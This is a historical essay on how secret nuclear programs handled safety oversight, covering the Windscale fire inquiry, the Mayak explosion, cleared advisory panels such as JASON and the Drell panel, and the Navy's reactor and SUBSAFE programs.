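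Penney's committee concluded that the primary cause of the fire was the second heating, which the staff had applied "too soon and too rapidly." It praised how they fought the fire and found no immediate damage to anyone's health. It criticized the organization much more strongly, finding that the instruments were inadequate for the procedure and that nobody had clearly defined the duties of the Authority's chief safety officer, the medical officer and Windscale's own radiation staff. The committee called for clearer responsibility for health and safety and for better-defined dose limits.

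Insiders could work this fast because they needed no clearances and no lessons in reactor physics. They were also hard on their employer. Macmillan thought they had written the report with "scrupulous honesty, even ruthlessness." They may have been so frank partly because they were writing for the Authority and not for the newspapers, much as the ignition report, written for other physicists, admitted doubts.

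Their choice of primary cause is more open to question. Penney's bomb program was the customer for Windscale's plutonium and tritium. An outsider might have looked further back than October 8 and asked why the pile was running hotter than its designers intended, full of flammable cartridges, with thermocouples in the wrong places. Lorna Arnold, the Authority's official historian, asked this decades later when she studied the files. *No stranger to fall-out* (Barnaby 1998), an interview with Arnold, quotes her book's conclusion that the fire was "an accident waiting to happen." There is no evidence that Penney shielded his program, but his position made it awkward for him to judge how much its demands had contributed to the fire.

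### What Macmillan withheld

The Authority wanted the government to publish the whole report. Arnold found Macmillan's copy in the files. A note from his private secretary said that the report was technical and that Macmillan would not want to read it, but Macmillan had marked every page in red.

Macmillan kept the report secret partly because its severe criticism might destroy public confidence in the Authority. His other reason, which seems to have mattered more, was that he was close to restoring the wartime partnership with the United States on nuclear weapons, which the 1946 law had ended. Some influential Americans were still opposed, and a report showing that the British had mismanaged a reactor would have helped them. Richard Wakeford, who edited the journal that reprinted the report in 2017, gives this explanation in *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*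 (Davies, 2017). The two countries signed their agreement in 1958.

Macmillan's two reasons were to protect a negotiation and a reputation, not to keep weapons information from the Soviet Union. Some AEC officials had acted on similar motives when they withheld medical reports because of possible lawsuits. Macmillan's reason was more serious, since Britain's defense policy depended on the agreement. It is doubtful that publishing the report would have wrecked the agreement. Arnold thinks the Americans were won over mostly because Britain had designed a working hydrogen bomb by itself, though Macmillan could not have been sure of that in October 1957.

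On November 8, 1957, Macmillan told the House of Commons that he was anxious to give it "the fullest possible information" and presented a White Paper, an official government statement. It included a "less technical version" of the committee's report on the cause and an annex explaining why the new civil power stations could not have the same accident. In his introduction, Macmillan blamed the fire partly on the instruments and partly on faults of judgment by the operating staff. In a filmed interview that Reuters (1957) distributed that month, Penney likewise said "It was both" when asked whether man or gear had failed.

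### What the withholding cost

The secrecy harmed the Windscale staff most directly. The White Paper blamed operators without naming them, so reporters went looking for the culprits and named at least one man who had been away throughout the crisis. Ronald Gausden, who managed the piles, was 36 and took it hard. Readers of the full report would have seen how little guidance and instrumentation he and his colleagues had. Arnold wrote her history of the accident because she thought the staff had been treated unfairly. She told Barnaby that a "pretty well-known man" had pressed her to take the point out, the only time anyone had put that kind of pressure on her.

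It is harder to show that secrecy caused a loss of technical knowledge. When the government released the report in January 1988, the energy secretary, Cecil Parkinson, told the House that it contained nothing new on the fire's causes or effects. He counted four White Papers within a year of the accident and some 70 published reports in all (Hansard, 1988). He was defending the government's record, but the evidence gives him some support. The White Paper summarized the technical findings faithfully. In September 1958 Authority scientists presented their measurements of the contamination at a United Nations conference in Geneva, in a paper later reprinted, *District Surveys following the Windscale Incident, October 1957* (Dunster, Howells and Templeton, 1958). Within a year of the accident, foreign experts could read how the iodine had spread and how the milk ban had worked.

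They could not get the detailed evidence of how a capable organization had drifted into the accident. Even Hinton was not allowed to see the report, although he had overseen the building of Windscale and now headed the state electricity company that was about to operate Britain's nuclear power stations. The annex was right that the power stations' reactors could not fail in the same way, but confused safety duties and insufficient instructions can cause trouble in a reactor of any design.

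Later neglect of the accident is weaker evidence against Macmillan. *Scientific justifications for the political decision-making on environmental remediation*, a study of the cleanup after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, notes that even technical experts in Japan knew little about Windscale, although it was perhaps the closest precedent. By 2011 the report had been public for 23 years and the monitoring data for more than fifty, so secrecy can't have been the main reason they knew so little.

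Withholding the report also left suspicions that the government could not dispel. On November 8, an MP asked Macmillan whether an unusual experiment had been under way. He answered that there had been no special experimentation for civil or military purposes and that the staff had been doing routine maintenance. This accurately described the heating procedure, but he did not mention the cartridges for the hydrogen bomb, one of which might have started the fire. For thirty years, people speculated that the full report hid an illicit experiment or a secret weapons material. Publishing it in 1957 would have shown that Penney's committee had looked for evidence of such things and found none.

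People who lived close to Windscale seem to have been calmer. The plant's medical officer told Arnold that alarm about the accident "varied inversely as the square of the distance from London." Gethin Davey, the general manager, had gone to local meetings for years before the fire to explain the plant's work, and after it he and his senior staff talked with miners and farmers again.

### What changed in Britain

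Neither pile ever ran again. To address the organizational failings, Macmillan asked Sir Alexander Fleck, the chairman of the chemical company ICI, to lead three committees on the Authority's structure, its health and safety arrangements and the technical lessons. Macmillan admitted that Fleck was not a reactor specialist, but Fleck knew how to run large, dangerous chemical plants. The government published his reports, which led the Authority to set up a separate health and safety branch, so that the people who checked a reactor no longer belonged to the group that had to meet its production targets.

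A 1959 law went further by requiring a license to operate a commercial reactor. The new Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, which Gausden joined in 1960 and headed from 1976, could refuse one. But the law exempted the Authority's sites, so Windscale did not need a license until a new state company took it over in 1971. The United States made the same division between civil and weapons sites in the 1970s.

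### The explosion at Mayak

Mayak, the Soviet counterpart of Hanford, was a plutonium factory in the southern Urals, next to a closed city that did not appear on maps. It stored the intensely radioactive liquid left over from plutonium extraction in buried steel and concrete tanks. The waste produced so much heat that the tanks needed constant cooling. The cooling failed in one tank, the liquid evaporated, and on September 29, 1957, the remaining dry salts exploded with the force of many tons of TNT.

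The explosion released about 20 million curies of radioactive material. Nine tenths of it fell close to the tank, and the wind carried the rest northeast in a strip about 300 kilometers long. Much of the lasting contamination was strontium-90, which has a half-life of about 29 years, so a temporary ban on milk would not have been enough.

Davies puts the number of people evacuated at 10,000. Soldiers moved about a thousand from the nearest villages in the first days, but most of the others stayed for months, some for well over a year, and ate what they grew. Officials had the villagers' animals killed and their houses destroyed without telling them why. Nobody has a reliable count of how many became ill. The accident is usually called the Kyshtym disaster, after the nearest town marked on publicly available maps.

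The CIA had received reports of a nuclear accident near Mayak by about 1959 but did not make them public. After its files were released in the late 1970s under the Freedom of Information Act, critics argued that it had kept quiet to protect the American nuclear industry. That is possible, but intelligence agencies seldom publish what they learn about an enemy's weapons plants, and the reports were secondhand and contradictory.

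The story reached the Western public almost by accident in November 1976, when Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, mentioned the explosion in a *New Scientist* article as though it were common knowledge. Sir John Hill, chairman of the Authority that had run Windscale, dismissed it as rubbish because he did not believe that buried waste could explode in that way. Hill knew a great deal about nuclear waste, but he based his judgment on the tanks he was familiar with.

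Medvedev then set out to prove it from Soviet scientific journals. Biologists there had published many papers on how strontium-90 moved through lakes, plants and animals, without explaining how it had got there. He showed that the contaminated lakes and forests were far too large for a deliberate experiment, and that the dates in the papers pointed to the autumn of 1957. Scientists at Oak Ridge reviewed much of the same literature and agreed that a major accident had occurred. Analysts at Los Alamos, working from similar evidence, doubted that a single explosion was responsible. Outsiders could establish that the land was contaminated and roughly when, but they disagreed about what had failed inside the tank until the Soviet government acknowledged the accident in 1989.

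People inside the Soviet program did learn from the Mayak explosion. The authorities opened a research station on the contaminated land in 1958, and its scientists spent decades working out how to farm there and which crops absorbed the least strontium. Some of them went to help at Chernobyl in 1986, when their government still had not admitted how they had gained their experience. Hanford also stored high-level waste in underground tanks, but for 32 years the engineers who looked after them had no official account of how the Mayak tank had exploded.

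## Advisory committees with security clearances

Penney's committee investigated a reactor fire after it happened. A secret program can also have outside scientists look for problems before an accident, without publishing anything, by giving them security clearances. A government office, usually called the sponsor, asks a panel of these scientists a question and gives it access to the relevant files. The panel sends its report to the sponsor, which decides how to respond and how much of the report to publish.

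Four American panels worked in roughly this way. The AEC set up the Reactor Safeguard Committee in 1947 to judge whether its reactors endangered people nearby. Congress created the General Advisory Committee in the 1946 atomic energy law to advise the AEC on science, materials and weapons. JASON is a group of academic scientists who have worked on defense problems for part of each summer since 1960. The Drell panel, chaired by the Stanford physicist Sidney Drell, examined the safety of American warheads for Congress in 1990.

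| Panel | Who chose the members | Who chose the questions | Who received the answer | Who had to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safeguard Committee | The AEC | The AEC, which sent it reactor plans | The AEC | Nobody |
| General Advisory Committee | The president | Mostly the AEC | The AEC's commissioners | Nobody |
| JASON | JASON | The sponsor and JASON together | The sponsor | Nobody, though Congress has sometimes held back a program's money until JASON reviewed it |
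| Drell panel | The House Armed Services Committee | The same committee | The same committee, which published the report | Nobody |

These panels differ most from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in the last column. The secretary of energy must answer the board's formal recommendations in public.

### The Reactor Safeguard Committee

Teller, who in 1942 had raised the question of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, chaired the Reactor Safeguard Committee for six years. He remembered it as "about as popular—and also as necessary—as a traffic cop." Friends who wanted to build reactors called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention.

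Reactors were too new to have an accident record, and nobody wanted to learn about their dangers by trial and error near a city. So the committee asked each reactor's designers to imagine the worst possible accident and explain how they would prevent it. The members then tried to think of a worse one. If they found a plausible one, the designers' analysis had failed. The first engineer on the committee thought that safeguards should come from experience, not theory, and resigned after one meeting. By 1951 the AEC required a written hazards report on every planned reactor, covering the site, the possible accidents and the likely damage. These reports were an early version of what engineers now call a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

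In a 1950 report, the committee gave a rule of thumb for how far a reactor should be from the public:

R = 0.01√P

R is the exclusion distance in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. For a reactor of 250,000 kilowatts, the square root is 500, so the distance is 5 miles and the circle covers about 79 square miles. Quadrupling the power only doubles the distance, but the circle's area grows in proportion to the power, as does the amount of short-lived radioactive material in the core.

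*The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a paper by McCullough, Mills and Teller for a 1955 United Nations conference in Geneva, calculates that a reactor of this size would still hold about 300 million curies of radioactivity a day after it shut down. A year of operation would produce about 100 kilograms of fission products, enough to contaminate a layer of air one kilometer deep and 1,000 kilometers on each side up to the limit for daily exposure. Five miles could not protect everyone from a release on that scale. *Determination of Reactor Exclusion Radii* (1958), a letter to the AEC's chairman, argues more modestly that distance reduces the hazard to people living at the boundary and gives the authorities some time to move them.

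The committee influenced reactor siting even before it had a formula. Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* recounts that the AEC had failed for more than two years to settle on a reactor program when the committee told it to put experimental reactors at a remote site away from its existing laboratories. Walter Zinn, who directed the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, agreed that a very conservative attitude was "not an unnecessary luxury" for a country with so much land. The AEC chose a site in the Idaho desert in 1949.

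Power companies, however, wanted reactors near their customers. A reactor producing 250,000 kilowatts of heat supplies only about 60,000 kilowatts of electricity, and a large modern reactor would need an exclusion radius of about 17 miles under the formula. Engineers proposed instead to enclose the reactor in a gas-tight building strong enough to hold whatever escaped from the core. McCullough and his coauthors accepted this substitute for distance in 1955, because remote sites would often make nuclear power uneconomic. By 1959 the AEC's staff was proposing an exclusion distance of a quarter mile for reactors under 100,000 kilowatts, where the formula would have required up to 3.2 miles. The industry objected even to a quarter mile. The plutonium reactors at Hanford had no such buildings and continued to rely on distance.

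The committee was good at anticipating accidents. The 1955 paper describes how the uranium and graphite in an air-cooled reactor might catch fire, burn in the cooling air and send fission products out through the exhaust, especially if nobody turned off the air. McCullough and colleagues presented the paper publicly two years before such a fire occurred at Windscale.

But the AEC reserved for itself the decision on how to balance safety against the needs of the program, and it controlled the committee's reports. In June 1956 the committee, by then reorganized as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, wrote to the AEC that it did not have enough information to say that a reactor planned near Detroit would be safe for the public. The AEC withheld the letter and issued a construction permit in August. (Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, with no known injuries.) A dissenting commissioner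 had told Congress about the advice before the AEC issued the permit, and a 1957 law required the committee to review civilian power reactors and publish its findings. The requirement did not cover the reactors that made plutonium for bombs.

Even with publication, the committee could be lenient. In 1958 it considered a small reactor at Elk River, Minnesota. In the designers' accident scenario, a person at the site boundary would have received a thyroid dose of 4,800 rems over eight hours, about 240 times the dose British officials had tried to keep children below after the Windscale fire. The committee said it disliked having such a reactor so close to a growing town, but approved the site on condition that the builders bought more land and met a limit on leaks.

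### The General Advisory Committee and the hydrogen bomb

The General Advisory Committee had nine members, and in the AEC's first years it may have had more influence than the commissioners. Oppenheimer chaired it, and its members included Fermi, Conant and the physicist Isidor Rabi.

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked its General Advisory Committee whether the AEC was doing enough for the country's defense, and in particular whether it should pursue the hydrogen bomb. The committee met on October 29 and 30. Its report lists some of the people it consulted, including the counselor of the State Department, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and an AEC intelligence official (General Advisory Committee, 1949). A group without clearances could not have questioned them about these matters.

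The eight members present unanimously advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, even though they thought such an effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. Six of them signed an annex saying that the country should never produce the weapon. They argued that if the Soviets built one anyway, America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with. Fermi and Rabi wrote a separate annex that called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other nations to renounce it too.

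When a lawyer asked Oppenheimer in 1954 whether the majority annex opposed only a crash program, he conceded, "No. It opposed the program," according to the transcript in Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*. Historians often describe the advice more narrowly, as advice against a crash program.

The commissioners were divided and sent the question to Truman with the committee's advice. They acknowledged in their memorandum (published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*) that they could not settle it themselves. On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. The public learned of his decision but could not read the case against the bomb until the government declassified most of the committee's report in 1974.

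The physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically right. The United States tested a fission bomb of 500 kilotons in 1952, and the Soviet Union did not test a hydrogen bomb of the modern type until late 1955. York thought the Americans could therefore have waited and still caught up. But nobody could have known those dates in 1949, and Soviet physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

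Whoever was right, the advice reached the president, who had the authority to reject it. The secrecy mattered more for Congress and the voters, who had to judge the largest weapons decision since the war without knowing that the government's scientific advisers had unanimously opposed it, or why.

### The security hearing of 1954

By 1953 Oppenheimer had left the committee, but he still had a clearance as an AEC consultant. The AEC suspended it that December. Most of the charges against him concerned his past associations with Communists, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and discouraged others from working on it.

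A three-member board heard the case in the spring of 1954. Roger Robb, the lawyer presenting the case against Oppenheimer, used the secret files to question him sentence by sentence about the 1949 advice. Oppenheimer had said the October meeting was surprisingly unanimous. Robb confronted him with a letter from the one absent member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, who had written beforehand that he could not conclude that the country should not build the bomb. Oppenheimer's own lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room during classified testimony. Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in other hands.

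The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the majority called his conduct on the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing." The AEC upheld the result four to one. Its majority relied on his character and associations and said it was not punishing him for his opinions. In 2022 the Department of Energy vacated the decision because the process had been unfair.

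The Oppenheimer case showed that a hostile lawyer could use confidential advice against the person who gave it, and that the agency receiving the advice could revoke the clearance an adviser needed to give any more. It did not establish that a cleared adviser would lose access for giving unwelcome advice. Rabi had called the hydrogen bomb evil, yet he kept his clearance and succeeded Oppenheimer as the advisory committee's chairman. Oppenheimer was unusually exposed because of his past, his lies to security officers during the war and his bad relations with Strauss, the AEC's chairman. It is impossible to know how many later advisers softened their reports because of the case, since those reports were also secret.

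### JASON

In January 1960, about 20 physicists formed JASON to advise the government on nuclear questions. Unlike members of most government panels, they chose their own successors. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) describes 30 to 40 scientists with top-secret clearances who met for six weeks every summer in La Jolla, California. Five to ten agencies brought them questions, which had to be specific enough to answer with equations and arguments from basic science. JASON avoided policy, so it would not have written anything like the annexes of 1949. Between half and three quarters of its studies were classified.

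JASON's members believe they are most useful on classified science, because nobody can send that work out for peer review and the small groups who do it can lose touch with reality. Sponsors told Finkbeiner much the same thing. An agency's own advisory board may be reluctant to oppose the director's favorite technology and so recommend more research. JASON has less reason to be polite. For example, it told the Pentagon that an electric gun small enough to fit on a tank would require too many unlikely breakthroughs, and the Pentagon canceled the program.

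JASON's members have sometimes raised a question themselves. POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats* recounts that in 1967 some of them heard a senior officer suggest that it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time" in Vietnam. They responded with a report arguing against using nuclear weapons there, which stayed classified until 2002, and nobody knows whether it changed any minds.

JASON's best-known work concerns whether the United States needs to keep testing its nuclear weapons. In 1995, at the Department of Energy's request, a group that included JASON members and four experienced designers and engineers from the weapons laboratories concluded that the country could be confident in its existing warheads without further tests, and that very small tests would add little. That August, President Clinton committed the country to a complete test ban. Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing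 a Key Independent-Research Program* (2019) credits the study with helping to make the test ban treaty a reality. This is a little generous, because the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 and it has never come into force, but the United States has relied on the study's main conclusion ever since.

The plutonium pit, the metal core of a warhead's fission stage, was one reason for doubt. Plutonium slowly damages itself as it decays, and the designers had no very old pits to examine. The weapons laboratories had earlier suggested that pits would last 45 to 60 years. In 2006 JASON reviewed newer laboratory work and agreed that most pit types would last at least 100 years, and that the laboratories had ways of dealing with the others. This weakened the case for a large new pit factory. Finkbeiner reports that one of JASON's stockpile studies also helped defeat the Bush administration's plan for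 a new warhead.

JASON was less reassuring when it returned to the subject in 2019. In a short public letter, it said that current assessments showed no imminent problem but that the laboratories had neglected research on aging. It urged the government to resume making pits as quickly as possible while the research continued. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which wanted to build pits, welcomed this advice. JASON depended on NNSA funding at the time. There is no evidence that the money influenced the letter, and thirteen more years without enough experiments were a good reason for caution. But most of the analysis was classified, so outsiders could not check it.

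JASON has also studied artificial intelligence. In a public 2017 report for the Pentagon, it found that the deep learning systems of the time lacked the reliability and accountability that military uses require, and that engineers had no good way to verify them. It also considered general human-level AI a distant prospect and dismissed talk of existential threats from AI as uninformed. Its assessment of deep learning systems has held up much better than these views. Cleared experts are valuable when they can calculate an answer from known science, but they may do little better than other experts at forecasting a fast-moving field, and a clearance doesn't help if most of the relevant evidence is public.

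### What a sponsor can take away

JASON has nearly been shut down twice because of its independence. Around 2002, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, told it to accept three new members. JASON replied that they did not meet its standards, and DARPA, which supplied nearly half of its budget, stopped funding it. Another Pentagon office took over the funding after the secretary of defense's staff intervened.

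That office's successor dropped JASON in March 2019. The stated reason was that the Pentagon now needed only one study. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) reports that the decision became public when Congressman Jim Cooper raised it at a hearing. Members of both parties objected. In June the NNSA became JASON's temporary sponsor, awarding an eight-month contract for three studies to MITRE, the nonprofit company that manages JASON's contracts and facilities (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies*, 2019).

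Congress then told the Pentagon to use JASON "on an ongoing basis." The Pentagon still requested no money for it, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so the House added $3 million. HigherGov, a site that tracks federal contracts, lists a new Pentagon contract from March 2021 with a ceiling of about $47 million. In May 2026, with MITRE's contract due to expire on August 27, the Pentagon began looking for an organization to manage the group, which had grown to about 70 members (HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* reproduces the notice). An order from March 2026, worth up to $7.0 million, runs until the end of February 2027, so the group seems to have support until then.

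JASON survived both times because it had supporters in Congress and several sponsors. A panel with only one sponsor would probably have had to accept the three new members or close.

Sponsors can also withhold a report without ending their relationship with the advisory committee. In 2009 the Pentagon refused to release most of an unclassified JASON report on its basic research, citing the report's "subjective evaluations, opinions and recommendations" rather than military secrets. FAS obtained a few paragraphs. One finding was that independent experts generally did not review the Pentagon's research portfolio critically.

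Most other defense panels have less protection, since the department picks their members and can reorganize them. Access to secrets does not make advisers independent of the people who chose them. In 2026 the department merged the Defense Science Board, which dated from 1956, into a new board. *Lawsuit says Pentagon's future warfare panel lacks transparency and balance* (Terrill, 2026) reports that three watchdog groups have sued over another panel, arguing that defense industry executives should not be shaping the Pentagon's priorities.

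### Peurifoy's warnings and the Drell panel

Warhead safety depends on keeping an accident from becoming a nuclear explosion. A warhead contains ordinary explosive that compresses a plutonium pit. In a crash or fire, an electrical fault might fire the detonators the way they are designed to fire, or the explosive might go off by itself. The second would scatter plutonium and, in a badly designed warhead, could also cause a small nuclear explosion.

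In 1973, Robert Peurifoy took charge of weapon development at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the electrical and mechanical parts of American warheads. He concluded that many older bombs could not be relied on to stay safe in a fire. His colleague Stanley Spray used to show visitors scorched circuit boards whose charred insulation conducted electricity, so a fire could connect a bomb's power supply to its detonators along an unplanned path. Sandia's remedy was to surround the firing circuits with a barrier that would open only for a unique signal, and to add parts that would fail harmlessly in heat before the barrier did.

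In November 1974, at Peurifoy's urging, Sandia vice president Glenn Fowler wrote to the AEC that the Air Force's older bombs needed new safety devices or should be retired. Officials ordered studies. The military thought the weapons had a good record, and money spent repairing old bombs could not be spent on new ones. Some bombs were repaired in the 1980s, but bombers on alert continued to carry an older missile, the SRAM-A.

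In September 1980 an engine caught fire on a B-52 loaded with these missiles at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The fire burned for about three hours, but a strong wind kept the flames away from the missiles. Batzel, the Livermore director, told senators in a closed hearing in 1988 that a change in the wind could have spread plutonium over about 60 square miles.

Peurifoy knew the designs, had test results and held a senior job, all of which outside reviewers usually lack. But he could complain only to the organizations that would have to pay for the repairs. The problem became public in the spring of 1990, after the directors of the weapons laboratories recommended taking the SRAM-A off alert bombers. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney removed the missiles in June.

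The House Armed Services Committee then asked Drell to lead a review with John Foster, a former Livermore director, and Charles Townes, who had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. They reported in December that only about half the warheads in the stockpile had Sandia's modern electrical protection, and about a quarter had an explosive that resists fire and impact.

They also reported that new three-dimensional computer models had shown some warheads to be less safe than the designers had believed. The standard required a chance of less than one in a million that the explosive going off at a single point would produce a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT. Earlier confidence in the warheads' safety had depended on simpler models that, like the one used for Bravo's fallout, were incomplete.

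The panel was most concerned about the W88, the newest warhead on the Navy's Trident II missile. To save weight and space, the designers had used the more sensitive explosive and arranged the warheads around the missile's third-stage motor, whose propellant could detonate. If a crane dropped a loaded missile in port, the motor might set off the warheads. Drell and his colleagues urged the government to study whether to redesign the system, and to give safety higher priority relative to military performance.

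Both supporters and critics of the weapons could use these findings. Britain was buying Trident, and when members of the House of Lords asked about the report in 1991, a minister replied that all three panelists had testified that the American stockpile was safe (Hansard 1991). Some officials in Washington cited the safety problems as a reason to continue nuclear testing, since new warhead designs would have to be tested.

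The largest changes came in September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert and withdrew the Army's nuclear artillery shells, some of which also had safety problems. The Soviet Union was collapsing, so the government could give up weapons it had refused to pay to fix. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a 1995 assessment by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group, found that the panel's concerns had mostly been resolved and that the retirement of older weapons was one of the main reasons.

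The Drell panel discovered less than Peurifoy's group had, but it had a better audience. Its sponsor voted on the weapons' budgets, did not build or operate them, and was willing to publish the findings. The government still made the final choice, and the Navy decided against an expensive redesign of the W88, which remains in service with the more sensitive explosive.

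## Naval reactors and submarines: strong safety authority inside a secret program

Peurifoy knew what was wrong with the older bombs, but he could not order anyone to fix them. In the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, by contrast, the engineers who understand the reactors also decide whether a ship may start one. The program is largely secret and mostly regulates itself, yet it has never reported a reactor accident, which makes it the best evidence that a closed program can manage a serious hazard.

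The Navy has two separate arrangements for keeping its submarines safe. An office called Naval Reactors is responsible for the nuclear power plants. A program called SUBSAFE, which the Navy created after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, is meant to prevent flooding and to help a flooding submarine get back to the surface.

### One office for a reactor's whole life

Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain, went to Oak Ridge after the war to learn reactor technology, and by 1949 he had arranged to build submarine reactors jointly for the Navy and the AEC. His group sent the first nuclear submarine, Nautilus, to sea in 1955, and he ran the program until 1982. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's official handbook (2025), the office he led is responsible for a reactor from research and design through operation to disposal, and for training its operators. The office therefore has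 to deal with any problems caused by shortcuts in its own designs.

In 1982, the year Rickover retired, President Reagan signed an order protecting the director's position. The order sets an eight-year term and requires the president to approve the appointment (Reagan Library, 1982). The director holds posts in both the Navy and the DOE, and the two secretaries must agree to end the term early, so a Navy secretary who is tired of delays can't replace the director without the energy secretary's agreement. The director reports to the DOE through the National Nuclear Security Administration but also has direct access to the secretary of energy (U.S. Code, *50 USC 2406*). A later president can't undo the order alone, because the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) keeps it in force until a new law changes it.

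The most detailed description of how the office makes decisions comes from NASA (2003), which was studying the Navy's methods when it lost the space shuttle Columbia. A Naval Reactors official helped write and verify the description, so it probably reflects how the office intends the system to work.

A change to a reactor usually starts as a written recommendation from one of two laboratories that work only for the program. The laboratory must reach its own view without asking what headquarters wants, and it must include any dissenting opinions and explain why it did not follow them. A headquarters engineer then drafts a reply and sends it to the other affected sections. Engineers there must be satisfied with the whole action as well as the part in their own specialty. The director gets a copy of the draft on pink paper and can put the reply on hold. If the engineers can't agree, those who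 object write a dissent, and the director either decides or orders more study.

The office's safety section has no veto. It is one of about 25 sections. Its head manages no equipment, and so has little reason to trade safety for lower costs. The engineer who proposes a change remains responsible for its safety, as does everyone who approves it. The laboratories warn their staff not to let outside reviews weaken this sense of responsibility. The main contractors earn a fixed fee with no bonuses, which removes one incentive to hurry.

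### Operators and small faults

Like Feynman at Oak Ridge, Rickover insisted that operators understand why a procedure works. At least two senior engineers interview every officer who applies to run a reactor. The director then interviews each applicant and decides whom to accept. Officers and enlisted sailors spend 24 weeks in the classroom and another 24 training on a working reactor before they join a ship. Most must requalify every two years, and an examining board visits each ship annually to test the crew and watch them handle simulated emergencies.

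Ships and training sites must report departures from normal operation, including blown fuses and loose wires. The people involved meet quickly to establish the facts, without assigning blame, and then propose a correction for headquarters to review. The director receives a copy of every report. In the course for future commanding officers, one instructor lectures on megacuries of radioactivity and another on picocuries, which are a billion billion times smaller. The lectures are meant to show that a crew that worries about even tiny amounts of radioactivity should never have to deal with huge ones.

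The Navy also limits its reactor alarms to those that require an operator to act, and it does not routinely run a reactor while an alarm remains uncorrected. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, more than 50 alarms were already on before the 1979 accident, and about 100 more came on as it began.

### The safety record and who can check it

As of December 2024, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program was operating 97 reactors. Its reactors had accumulated more than 7,600 combined years of service, and its ships had traveled 177 million miles. The program reported no reactor accidents and no release of radioactivity that had harmed people or the environment.

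This is an impressive record, but it can't show that the risk is tiny. If the true rate were a constant one accident per 2,500 reactor-years, the chance of getting through 7,600 reactor-years without an accident would still be about 5 percent. With 97 reactors, that rate would mean an accident about every 26 years. A claim that the risk is much lower has to rest on the engineering as well as the record.

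The figures also come from the program itself, though outsiders can check some of the underlying evidence. The Environmental Protection Agency and state governments take samples around naval bases and shipyards, and the program reports that they have found no discernible effect. The program also cites university studies of submariners and shipyard workers, the largest covering more than 370,000 people, and says that none linked cancer to radiation from the work.

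Far fewer people can examine the reactors. For each new design, Naval Reactors submits a classified safety analysis to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the successor to Teller's committee. The NASA study states that independent outside review of reactor safety is "limited to" these two bodies. Their reviewers have experience with civilian reactors, and the Navy has made some changes in response to their comments. But the Navy asks for these reviews voluntarily and does not need a license from the commission to run a reactor.

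The most thorough outside check came when a House subcommittee chairman asked the General Accounting Office to investigate allegations of unsafe conditions at Knolls, one of the program's two laboratories. GAO (1991) sent a memo to more than 4,000 people who worked for Knolls or its subcontractors, inviting them to report problems on weekends or after hours. Its staff took their own air samples for asbestos, and its nuclear engineer reviewed the reactor designs. GAO also read over 1,700 incident reports from the program's land-based reactors and found no accident that had damaged fuel. It concluded that the allegations had no basis, although past work had left some contamination that needed monitoring.

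GAO also looked for signs that the office used secrecy to hide embarrassing problems, as AEC officials had with medical reports. It found some wrongly classified documents, but they were no more likely to concern problems than the unclassified ones. However, it thought the amount of secret material had made the public suspicious.

The incident reports in that review came from reactors on land, so they provide little direct evidence about the ships. Still, the program has trained more than 158,000 operators, and it would have been difficult to keep all of them quiet about a melted core. Outsiders are much less able to tell whether the Navy has had near misses at sea.

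### Thresher

On April 10, 1963, Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England with 112 Navy personnel and 17 civilians aboard. The submarine was the first of a new class and had just spent nine months in a shipyard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's account of the probable cause.

Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. In the shipyard, inspectors had tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the condition that the testing did not delay the ship. About 14 percent of those were substandard. If the others were similar, the submarine had more than 400 substandard joints. The Navy believes that at least one burst and flooded the engine room, where the crew could not reach the equipment to stop the water. Salt spray then shorted electrical circuits, and the reactor shut down, leaving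 the submarine without propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing air into the ballast tanks, but moisture probably froze in the air lines and blocked them.

The shipyard had evidence of the danger before Thresher sailed, but the schedule limited how much more it could collect. The reactor program was also involved, though it does not count the sinking as a reactor accident. The Independent reports that documents released decades later describe inadequate training for a reactor shutdown at depth.

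### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy restricted the depth of all its submarines and set up SUBSAFE within two months. The program covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out or help it recover from flooding. Other offices deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Engineers mark the program's boundary on diagrams of each submarine, so a worker can look up whether a particular valve is covered.

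Inside the boundary, the Navy requires what it calls objective quality evidence, such as weld records and pressure test results, signed by the person who did the work. Without this evidence the Navy will not certify the submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done," in Sullivan's words. The Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine, and anyone who later opens a system inside the boundary has to document the work and show that the system is sound again.

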